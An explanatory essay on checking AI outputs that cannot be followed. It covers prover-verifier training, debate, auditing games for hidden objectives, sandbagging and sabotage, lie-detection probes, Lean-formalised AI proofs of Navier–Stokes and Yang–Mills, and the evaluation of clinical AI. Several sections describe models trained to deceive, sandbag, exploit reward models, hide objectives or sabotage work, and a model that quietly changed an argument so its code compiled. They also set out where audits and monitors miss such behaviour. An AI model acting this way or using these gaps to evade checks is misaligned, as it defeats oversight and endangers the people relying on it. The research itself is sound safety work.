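4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers found that training a model only to get answers right made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging those solutions. Prover-verifier training made people better at judging the helpful solutions, although the small verifier, not people, had judged solutions during training. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same procedure produces a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes. The model trained for readability also solved fewer problems than one trained purely for correctness.

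The hospital would have trouble using this method directly because the training rewards depend on knowing which solutions are right, and nobody knows the right dose for the woman. The hospital could train the model on textbook cases and hope that it also gives checkable reasons for unusual patients, but the hospital would have to test that.

### Debate before a less able judge

Some arguments are too long for anyone to check in full. *AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each model attacks the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge needs to examine only the disputed steps. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones.

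Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story but could see quotations that a program had checked against it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one.

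These judges lacked information that the debaters had. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters had the text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information. The mixed results are the relevant ones for the woman's half dose, because the cardiologists have already read her record.

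Debate also has a known failure, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can give an argument so long that its opponent is sure it contains a mistake but can't find it. Suppose an argument for the half dose has 200 steps and one is false. If the opponent can point to the false step, the judge only has to check that one. If neither debater knows where it is, a judge who checks 10 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The judge can't reject every long argument, because a correct one may look the same. Prover-verifier training has a similar weakness, since a small verifier may also miss the one false step.

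### Auditing games

Even if every argument a model gives can be checked, the model could have an objective that appears in none of them. To test whether auditors can find such an objective, researchers run *auditing games*, in which one team trains a model with a fault and others try to discover it. The organisers know the fault, so they can score the auditors.

The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly, including exploiting the reward models' flaws, and then trained it to hide this objective. The objective showed up in odd habits, such as recommending bottled water too often, which Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes.

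Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, used sparse autoencoders to look for revealing features, and tried prompts designed to draw out information the model would otherwise withhold. In one of these, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model that has learned to withhold information as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as somebody else.

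The result suggests that access to the weights and training data matters, but only one team lacked access, and it lacked both, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two it needed. Every team also investigated a model that had a hidden objective, so the game could not measure false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models for that reason. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. One team trained two models to imitate a weaker model in some or all tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. It also supplied three harmless models, two of them trained to have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes.

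The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They judged each harmless model more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and the only model they were confident in recommending for use was a sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that test. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

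This is a warning for anyone who audits unexplained outputs, since the harmless models looked suspicious partly because they were odd. If the hospital's system writes strange notes and recommends strange doses, the notes are poor evidence that the doses are bad.

Auditors do much better when a model misbehaves openly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated program held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a researcher with two hours to review the results identified all five correctly. The program's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The program had usually flagged the individual incriminating conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence. The researcher found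 it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An auditor of the hospital's system should likewise read the worst individual cases rather than rely on an average.

### Testing the auditing tools

Human teams are expensive and can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have started using AI agents as auditors. Anthropic found that a single agent discovered the hidden objective in 13% of attempts at the game designed by Marks and colleagues. Agents often fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internals were important for finding the objective.

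That game has only one model, which Anthropic had also used to develop the agents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

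| Tool given to the agent in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
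| Conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that do need it raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The hardest models had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger kind. Success on those models averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

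The agent can also fail to use the right evidence when a tool finds it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Other tools wasted the agent's time. For example, adjusting activations towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the agent, so a more capable model might use the same tools better.

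*How to train your model organism* (2026) ran similar audits on clinical models with planted biases. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often the auditing agent found the bias from conversation alone (a correlation of 0.79). All three methods that used the model's internals helped the agent find racial bias, but one of them, adjusting the activations, made it worse at finding age bias. A hospital's system could easily have an age bias like this, treating 70-year-olds differently without ever saying so.

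There is also some doubt about how much the more elaborate tools discover. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave an agent a searchable database of 26 million activations, each stored with the text that produced it. To interpret an unknown activation, the agent looks up similar ones, guesses what their texts have in common, removes that idea from the activation and searches again. This method outperformed sparse autoencoders and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe activations, including at extracting secrets from models. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that the trained tools mostly recover patterns already in their training text. Their own method did poorly on legislation until they added legal documents to the database. If the hospital's system relies on something that no document describes, all these tools might miss it or mislabel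 it as something familiar.

### When a model represents one thing and reports another

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a model to report what it represents about the world instead of what a person would believe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in 2021. Suppose the hospital's system represents, somewhere in its activations, that the half dose will keep the woman out of hospital this month but that she will probably die within two years. The cardiologists want to know this, so they train a *reporter*, a small network that reads the activations and answers questions about what will happen. They train it on past cases labelled with the answers that doctors consider right.

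Two different reporters would fit those labels. One translates what the system represents, and the other works out what a doctor would conclude from the record and reports that. They agree whenever the doctors are right, but when the doctors are wrong, the second fits the labels better, so collecting more labels from the same doctors would not help. For the woman's half dose, the first would report that she will probably die, and the second would report whatever her cardiologists expect.

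The hospital can label past cases by whether the patient survived. But most of those patients took the usual dose, so a reporter could predict their survival well and still be wrong about the unusual doses that need auditing. For many other questions, such as whether a long research argument is sound, there may never be a better label than an expert's opinion.

The simplest reporter is a linear probe, which turns a model's activations $h$ into the probability that a statement is a lie:

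$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities match the labels. As with the concept vectors in AlphaZero, this assumes that the idea corresponds to a direction in the activations.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to detect lies by four language models from each reply's text and the model's activations. In the training examples, researchers had told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. On new examples of the same kind, the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.99.

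On other kinds of lie, the average was only 0.67. In one kind, a model chose a different answer when the user expressed a harmful intention. Detectors for two of the language models did no better than chance on those lies. More training examples often made this problem slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned details specific to the training lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

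In the sandbagging game, probes for deception correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, and Taylor and colleagues say the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions than the auditors made. But the probes also reacted to habits like double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

The researchers in these experiments could also label a reply as a lie because they knew the right answer and had seen the model give it elsewhere, which the hospital cannot do. A probe trained on such questions might work on questions nobody can answer, but the poor results on unfamiliar lies are a reason to doubt it. A high lie score on the woman's recommendation would justify further investigation, but a low score should give little reassurance.

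### How much access an auditor needs

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that *black-box* audits, in which the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, are unreliable at finding rare failures and can't trace a problem to its source. They describe three other kinds of access. *White-box* access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. *Grey-box* access gives some of this. *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests.

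The auditing games partly support this. Training data helped greatly in the game by Marks and colleagues, and retraining exposed a sandbagging model that auditors had missed by talking to it. But the best tools in *AuditBench* were black-box. An auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box method, so the extra access should not make a sensible auditor worse off, though it adds methods that could waste time.

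The value of access also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access, data and computing power together on three tasks:

- **Measuring unequal treatment.** To estimate how much a system's average prediction differs between two groups, auditors gained most from more queries and more computing power. Access to internals added little, because the answer depends only on the outputs.
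- **Detecting doctored answers.** Here a dishonest developer sometimes returned the system's answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final answers did no better than chance, however much data they had. Each further look inside the system generally helped.
- **Detecting lies.** The layer of activations closest to the output gave most of the benefit. With it, 100 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.92, while 3,000 examples without any activations gave 0.90.

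A hospital that wants to know whether its system gives older patients lower doses can probably find out by querying it enough times. If the hospital doubts that the vendor is returning the system's real answers, it needs evidence beyond the answers it receives.

Auditors often get much less than this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

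### What to infer when an audit finds nothing

How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on how often the same audit finds an objective that is really there. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit and $s$ the chance that the audit would find one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

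In the invented example from the consistency checks, the woman's half dose passed, leaving a 42% chance that it was proxy exploitation, a 30% chance that it was an error and a 28% chance that it was an insight. Suppose an audit then looks for an objective behind any proxy exploitation and finds none. If the audit has the 58% success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, the chance of proxy exploitation falls from 42% to about 23%. At the 22% average for the hardest models, it falls only to 36%. To bring it below 5%, the audit would have to be able to find about 93% of such objectives.

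Nobody knows which success rate applies to a real system. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, because narrow training can leave clear traces. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a model deliberately trained to deceive auditors may be harder to catch than one that developed the same fault by accident. They also decline to estimate a general detection rate from ten models and one team of auditors.

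Repeating an audit with the same tools has limited value because the repeats tend to miss the same things. Four audits with a 22% success rate would together find about 63% of hidden objectives if they were independent. One behaviour in *AuditBench* was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found it through ordinary chat, and no white-box tool helped. But having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model, exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some models. A second audit should therefore use different methods, and preferably different people.

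The hospital could measure the auditors' success rate on its own system. It would train ten copies of the model, each with a different fault, such as lowering doses to delay readmissions beyond 30 days. It would mix in several harmless copies, to measure how often the auditors raise false alarms, and not tell the auditors which copies are which. Even if they found all ten faults, their true success rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a clean audit of the real system would leave a 16% chance of proxy exploitation. The odds of error to insight would remain 30 to 28, because neither involves a hidden objective that an audit could find.

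## Verifying a result whose reasoning cannot be followed

To find out whether the half dose is an error or an insight, the hospital has to check the dose itself. People can often check a result without knowing how it was found. It takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but if a program returns 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them, whether the program used a clever method or guessed.

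How well a result can be checked depends on the field. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and engineers can build a strange design and measure it. A hospital checking a treatment has to rely on records of past patients or run a trial. All these checks test a precise claim, which may differ from the one people care about.

### How a computer checks a proof

A *formal proof* is a proof that a program can check, written in a language such as Lean. The author states the theorem precisely and then writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. If every step does, the code compiles. Mathematicians have to trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to examine, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

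A valid formal proof can still prove the wrong thing. Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a statement that is true only because of them. A statement can also contain assumptions that contradict each other, so anything follows from them. The kernel would accept a proof in either case, so someone who knows the subject has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

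When an AI produces both a written proof and a formal one, the two may not contain the same argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, using a deliberately bad argument that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The argument is that the polynomial equals $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and that both factors are non-negative. The claim is true, but the argument is wrong because at $x=0$ the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1.

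They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The code compiled because Astra had used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without noting the change. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound. In another test, the written proof was correct, but Astra replaced it with a different correct proof.

Bastounis and colleagues explain that an AI translating a written argument into Lean typically keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the statement, not whether it follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it, so compiling is an unreliable proxy objective for faithful translation.

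An auditor could check a formal proof like this:

1. **Read the statement.** Have experts read the final theorem and every definition it depends on. They can skip the proofs, which are usually most of the code.
2. **Test the definitions.** Try them on cases with known answers. A definition of a smooth function should accept a straight line and reject a function with a jump.
3. **Compile the code independently.** Use a computer that the developer doesn't control. Search for `sorry`, the keyword that lets an author leave a gap, and list the axioms, in case someone has assumed the conclusion.
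4. **Compare the written argument.** If people intend to learn from it or build on it, match it to the code one result at a time.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ measures the internal friction and $f$ is any outside force. Jean Leray showed in 1934 that a fluid that starts out smooth stays smooth for at least a short time, as Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains, but nobody could show whether it stays smooth forever. The alternative is a *finite-time blow-up*, a moment at which the equations give part of the fluid an infinite speed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one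 of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen. It had begun work a week earlier, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then spent 17 hours formalising the result in Lean.

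Mathematicians found the 166-page paper very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford said that getting any human understanding out of it had been very difficult. But because the Lean code compiled, few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong.

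That confidence applies only to the Lean code. On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues published a comparison of parts of the code with the paper and found differences.

One difference is in a lemma about an operation $N$, which takes a function's rate of change in a fixed direction. Undoing $N$ can make a function rougher, so the lemma limits how rough the result can be. The paper claims that

$$\lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m}\ \le\ C_m\,\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+4}}$$

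where $\lVert F\rVert_{C^r}$ is the largest value reached by $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$. So the paper needs four more derivatives of $F$ than it controls in the result. The closest theorems in the Lean code need five.

The paper and the code both break $F$ into waves and add up their contributions. If $F$ has $n$ well-behaved derivatives, a wave of frequency $k$ has a size of at most about $1/|k|^n$. Taking $m$ derivatives multiplies this by up to $|k|^m$, and undoing $N$ can multiply it by about $|k|$ again, which gives $|k|^{m+1-n}$. In two dimensions, the total is finite if the contributions shrink faster than $1/|k|^2$. They shrink like $1/|k|^3$ with the paper's $n=m+4$ and like $1/|k|^4$ with the code's $n=m+5$, so the paper's version also looks right. But Lean has checked only the code's weaker version, so a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger one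 can't rely on the code.

The paper and the Lean version also differ in a step towards showing that two solutions with the same starting point must be identical. The paper bounds a pressure term using a measure of how large the difference between the two solutions is. The Lean version also uses a measure of how steeply that difference varies, and it's hard to say how the two bounds compare. The paper cites a theorem from the literature about the operations that recover pressure from velocity, while the Lean version uses an easier special case instead.

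Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That may well be true, but it would mean that Lean checked a different proof from the one mathematicians have been struggling to read.

Bastounis and colleagues say that they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem. They describe two mismatches in detail, and Astra also identified both when they asked it about those passages. They expect to find others in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but have made only preliminary checks.

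Bastounis and colleagues also claim that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is in general harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every case, so none could faithfully translate every possible text. People can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did, though the comparison is slow.

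There is a separate dispute about what the theorem says. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. The official problem allows solutions that would disappoint people, such as a blow-up in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force, although many mathematicians most want to know what a fluid does when left alone.

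By early November 2026, mathematicians were still trying to follow the written proof. They generally accept the theorem, but nobody has publicly verified the paper's argument line by line. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Another of the Millennium Prize problems is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

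On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence. The mathematician Peter Woit, a long-standing critic of hype in physics, quotes the announcement in a blog post (Woit, 2026, *Secret Unified Physics Slop*). OpenAI said that its models had finished the written proof on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October. But it left the release of the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. The mathematicians advising OpenAI on how to release results wanted it published immediately.

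On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied that the proof established existence. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that its members had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, called the result a very important milestone but thinks a proof of the mass gap is probably far off.

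Woit disputes that the committee checked the right statement. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that OpenAI proved only "weak existence". The usual way to construct such a theory is to replace space and time with a grid and make the grid finer and finer. A weak existence argument shows that these approximations stay within bounds, so some selection of them must approach a limit. It need not show what the limit is like, and different selections may have different limits. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … stays within bounds, but one selection of its terms settles at 1 and another at −1.

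The official description by Jaffe and Witten excludes weak existence as a solution unless other techniques establish properties of the limit. Woit says OpenAI has not established them, but Jaffe is on the committee that accepted the proof. The disagreement is about what a theorem must establish to count as a solution, so a million lines of valid Lean code can't settle it.

The committee has since released the written proof, after criticism of the secrecy. Woit writes in a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, that the committee's assessments of the basic Yang–Mills proof mainly check that the Lean code matches the written claims. Its assessments of two further theories, which include matter particles, are much less complete. OpenAI had described one as a completion of the Standard Model, physicists' current theory of particles. Woit objects that this theory has no Higgs field, the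 part of the Standard Model that gives many particles their mass. As with Navier–Stokes, the formal proof is much better established than OpenAI's interpretation of it.

### Checking a flood of results

Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 major mathematical problems a few weeks before the October announcement. With so many results, even a small error rate in the checking can do a lot of damage.

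Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that generates candidate discoveries, keeps those that pass a check, and then learns from what it has kept. Let $M$ be the share of its candidates that are both new and true, $U$ the share that are false, $r$ the chance that the check accepts a true candidate and $\delta$ the chance that it accepts a false one. Ignoring repeats, false results accumulate faster than new true ones when

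$$\delta U > rM$$

Suppose half of a system's candidate results are false, and its check accepts every true candidate and one false candidate in 1,000. At first, 500 of every 10,000 candidates might be both new and true, so the system would keep 500 discoveries and 5 mistakes. Once it has found the easy results, perhaps only 1 in 10,000 is new and true, and the same check would accept 5 mistakes for each discovery. Formal mathematics can largely avoid this problem because the proof checker Lean has a false-positive rate close to zero, provided the theorem is stated correctly. Laboratory tests and clinical records are much less reliable.

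### Detectors designed by a search program

LIGO, an observatory in the United States, detects gravitational waves by comparing laser light that has travelled along two four-kilometre arms. *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2025) describes a program that searched for better arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts. Some of the designs looked nothing like what a person would draw. The best could let astronomers see up to about 3.7 times as far as the best existing designs, and so observe up to 50 times the volume of the universe.

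These gains come from simulations, not from built detectors. *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work.*, first published in Quanta Magazine, quotes Adhikari as saying that one of the program's ideas could have made LIGO 10% or 15% more sensitive if it had been available when LIGO was built. That gain is much smaller than those simulated for the best designs, but still large for an instrument that thousands of people had spent decades improving.

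Another computer-generated design from Krenn's group entangles two particles of light that have never met, so that measurements on them are correlated. Physicists could already do this by starting with two entangled pairs and measuring one particle from each, but a program called PyTheus proposed a simpler arrangement. A team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and showed that it worked (*Entangling Independent Particles by Path Identity*, 2024). The team could test the design by checking whether the particles showed the predicted correlations, without knowing how PyTheus had found it.

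A simulation includes only the physics programmed into it, and a program searching for the highest simulated score tends to find designs that benefit from whatever is missing. The equations for light in these detectors are well understood, so the risk is smaller than in many fields. But real mirrors scatter light and move slightly, and a design that depends on dozens of perfectly aligned parts may work only in the simulation.

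A device may work for a reason that doesn't carry over to the next copy. Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes using a search program to configure a physical chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit did this very well, but it depended on some parts of the chip with no apparent connection to the output, and it did somewhat worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. An engineer who can't follow a design's logic should therefore test several copies, at different temperatures and with parts from different batches, before relying on it.

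### Judging treatment advice from old records

The hospital has thousands of records of what doctors did and what happened next. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate what would have happened under a different *policy*, the statisticians' term for a way of deciding.

The simplest method looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the system would have advised. These patients may be unusual, so the method gives more weight to those who received a treatment that doctors rarely chose for people in their condition. For a patient who went through $T$ decisions, the weight is

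$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $s_t$ is the patient's condition at decision $t$, $a_t$ is what the doctor did, $b$ is the probability that doctors do this in that condition, and $\pi$ is the probability that the system would advise it. The estimated result of following the system is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. If the system always advises a single action, $\pi$ is 1 when the doctor took that action and 0 otherwise. One disagreement then reduces a patient's weight to zero.

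Suppose there are 20,000 records of five decisions each, and doctors follow the advised action 5% of the time. The expected number of patients who received the advised action at all five decisions is

$$20{,}000\times 0.05^5\approx 0.006$$

The hospital would need about 320 million records to find 100 full matches. If doctors agreed with the advice half the time, the same 20,000 records would yield 625 matches, enough to estimate a death rate of 20% to within about three percentage points. The table shows how quickly the number of matches falls.

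| How often doctors take the advised action | Matches after one decision | After three decisions | After five decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.006 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 160 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 625 |
| 80% | 16,000 | 10,240 | 6,554 |

A single dose at discharge is easier to check against past records because it is only one decision. But doctors will rarely have chosen an unexplained dose for similar patients. If every cardiologist gives women like the 70-year-old the full dose, past records cannot show how those women would have done on half, however many records there are. Records are therefore least informative in the cases an auditor most needs to check, where experts would never act as advised.

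Statisticians can fill the gap with a model that predicts each patient's outcome under each treatment. A *doubly robust* estimate starts with the model's predictions and uses the matching records to correct them. For one decision, it is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(x_i,\pi(x_i))+\frac{m_i}{b(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(y_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

where $\hat q$ is the predicted outcome, $\pi(x_i)$ is the treatment the system advises for patient $i$, $y_i$ is what happened, and $m_i$ is 1 if the doctor gave the advised treatment and 0 if not. Where there are no matches, the correction disappears and only the prediction remains. The hospital would then be checking one model's advice with another model's guess.

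### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to evaluate an AI's treatment advice in this way concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, trained a system by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 intensive-care stays. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and let the system choose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. It received a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not.

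On about 79,000 stays from a separate set of American hospital records, the system's policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions. Patients also died least often when their doctors had given roughly the doses the system would have advised.

The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients. A useless policy of giving nobody any drugs would match the treatment of the healthiest patients and differ most from that of the sickest, so deaths would again be lowest where doctors had "agreed" with it. The evaluation tries to adjust for how ill patients were, but it can use only recorded information. If a doctor gave more fluid because a patient looked grey and confused, and nobody wrote that down, the adjustment will miss it.

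The estimate of the policy's value also rests on far fewer patients than the size of the database suggests. Over 72 hours, a decision every four hours makes 18 decisions. Even if doctors followed the advice half the time, 17,000 patients would yield about 0.07 full matches. Evaluators can soften the policy, so that it sometimes takes other actions and partial matches count a little, but a few records may still carry most of the weight. An auditor can measure this with the *effective sample size*:

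$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

If one of 1,000 patients has a weight of 100 and the other 999 each have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 4.

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), whose co-authors include three of the AI Clinician's developers, raises both problems. It advises readers to ask whether the system had all the information that influenced the doctors, and how many patients the estimate really depends on. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) is more critical. It examines the doses the AI Clinician advised for individual patients and disputes that the system's strategy was optimal.

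None of this shows that the AI Clinician's advice was bad. Its records could justify a trial but were too weak to justify changing treatment without one. They provided the most evidence about advice close to what doctors already did.

### Trials with new patients

In a *prospective trial*, researchers decide in advance whom to study and what to measure, then follow new patients. If they assign treatments at random, frailty and other unrecorded traits should be about equally common in each group. The hospital can therefore compare a half dose with a full dose without knowing why the system recommended either.

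A recent trial judged AI dosing advice by an outcome that doctors can measure within days. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), Ying, Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 149 hospital patients to insulin doses set by an AI system or by physicians. Patients in the AI group spent about 76% of the time within the target range for blood sugar, compared with about 74% in the physician group. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than physicians, but it doesn't show that the AI was better. The trial also used blood sugar as a proxy for the complications that patients want to avoid.

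In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues tested a language model that reviewed clinicians' decisions during 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Independent doctors who rated a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But the share of patients who later said they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study might have been too small to detect a real benefit, or some of the corrected errors might not have mattered. Doctors who rate advice would probably also mark a correct insight as a mistake if they could not follow the reasoning behind it.

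MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, shows why it can be worth waiting for a better outcome measure. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI decided which scans needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. In results published in 2025, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The higher detection rate is not clear evidence of success, because screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm.

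The researchers therefore counted *interval cancers*, which appear between one screening and the next and include cancers that the first screening missed. In results published in January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could easily be chance, but the AI group's result met the trial's standard for being no worse. This is stronger evidence than the detection rate alone, but it doesn't show whether fewer women died.

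A system that does well alone can also do badly when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and randomly assigned most of them to use a language model and the rest to use whatever sources they liked. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. The people using them did so in fewer than 35%, which was no better than the other group. A hospital should therefore test its cardiologists and its system together, as they would work in practice.

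All these studies measured average performance, which barely changes if a system is wrong only in the few cases where its advice looks strange. Suppose the hospital's system and its cardiologists disagree about only 2% of patients, and that following the system would reduce deaths within two years among those patients from 20% to 15%. Across all patients, deaths would fall from 20% to 19.9%. A trial would need about 2.5 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

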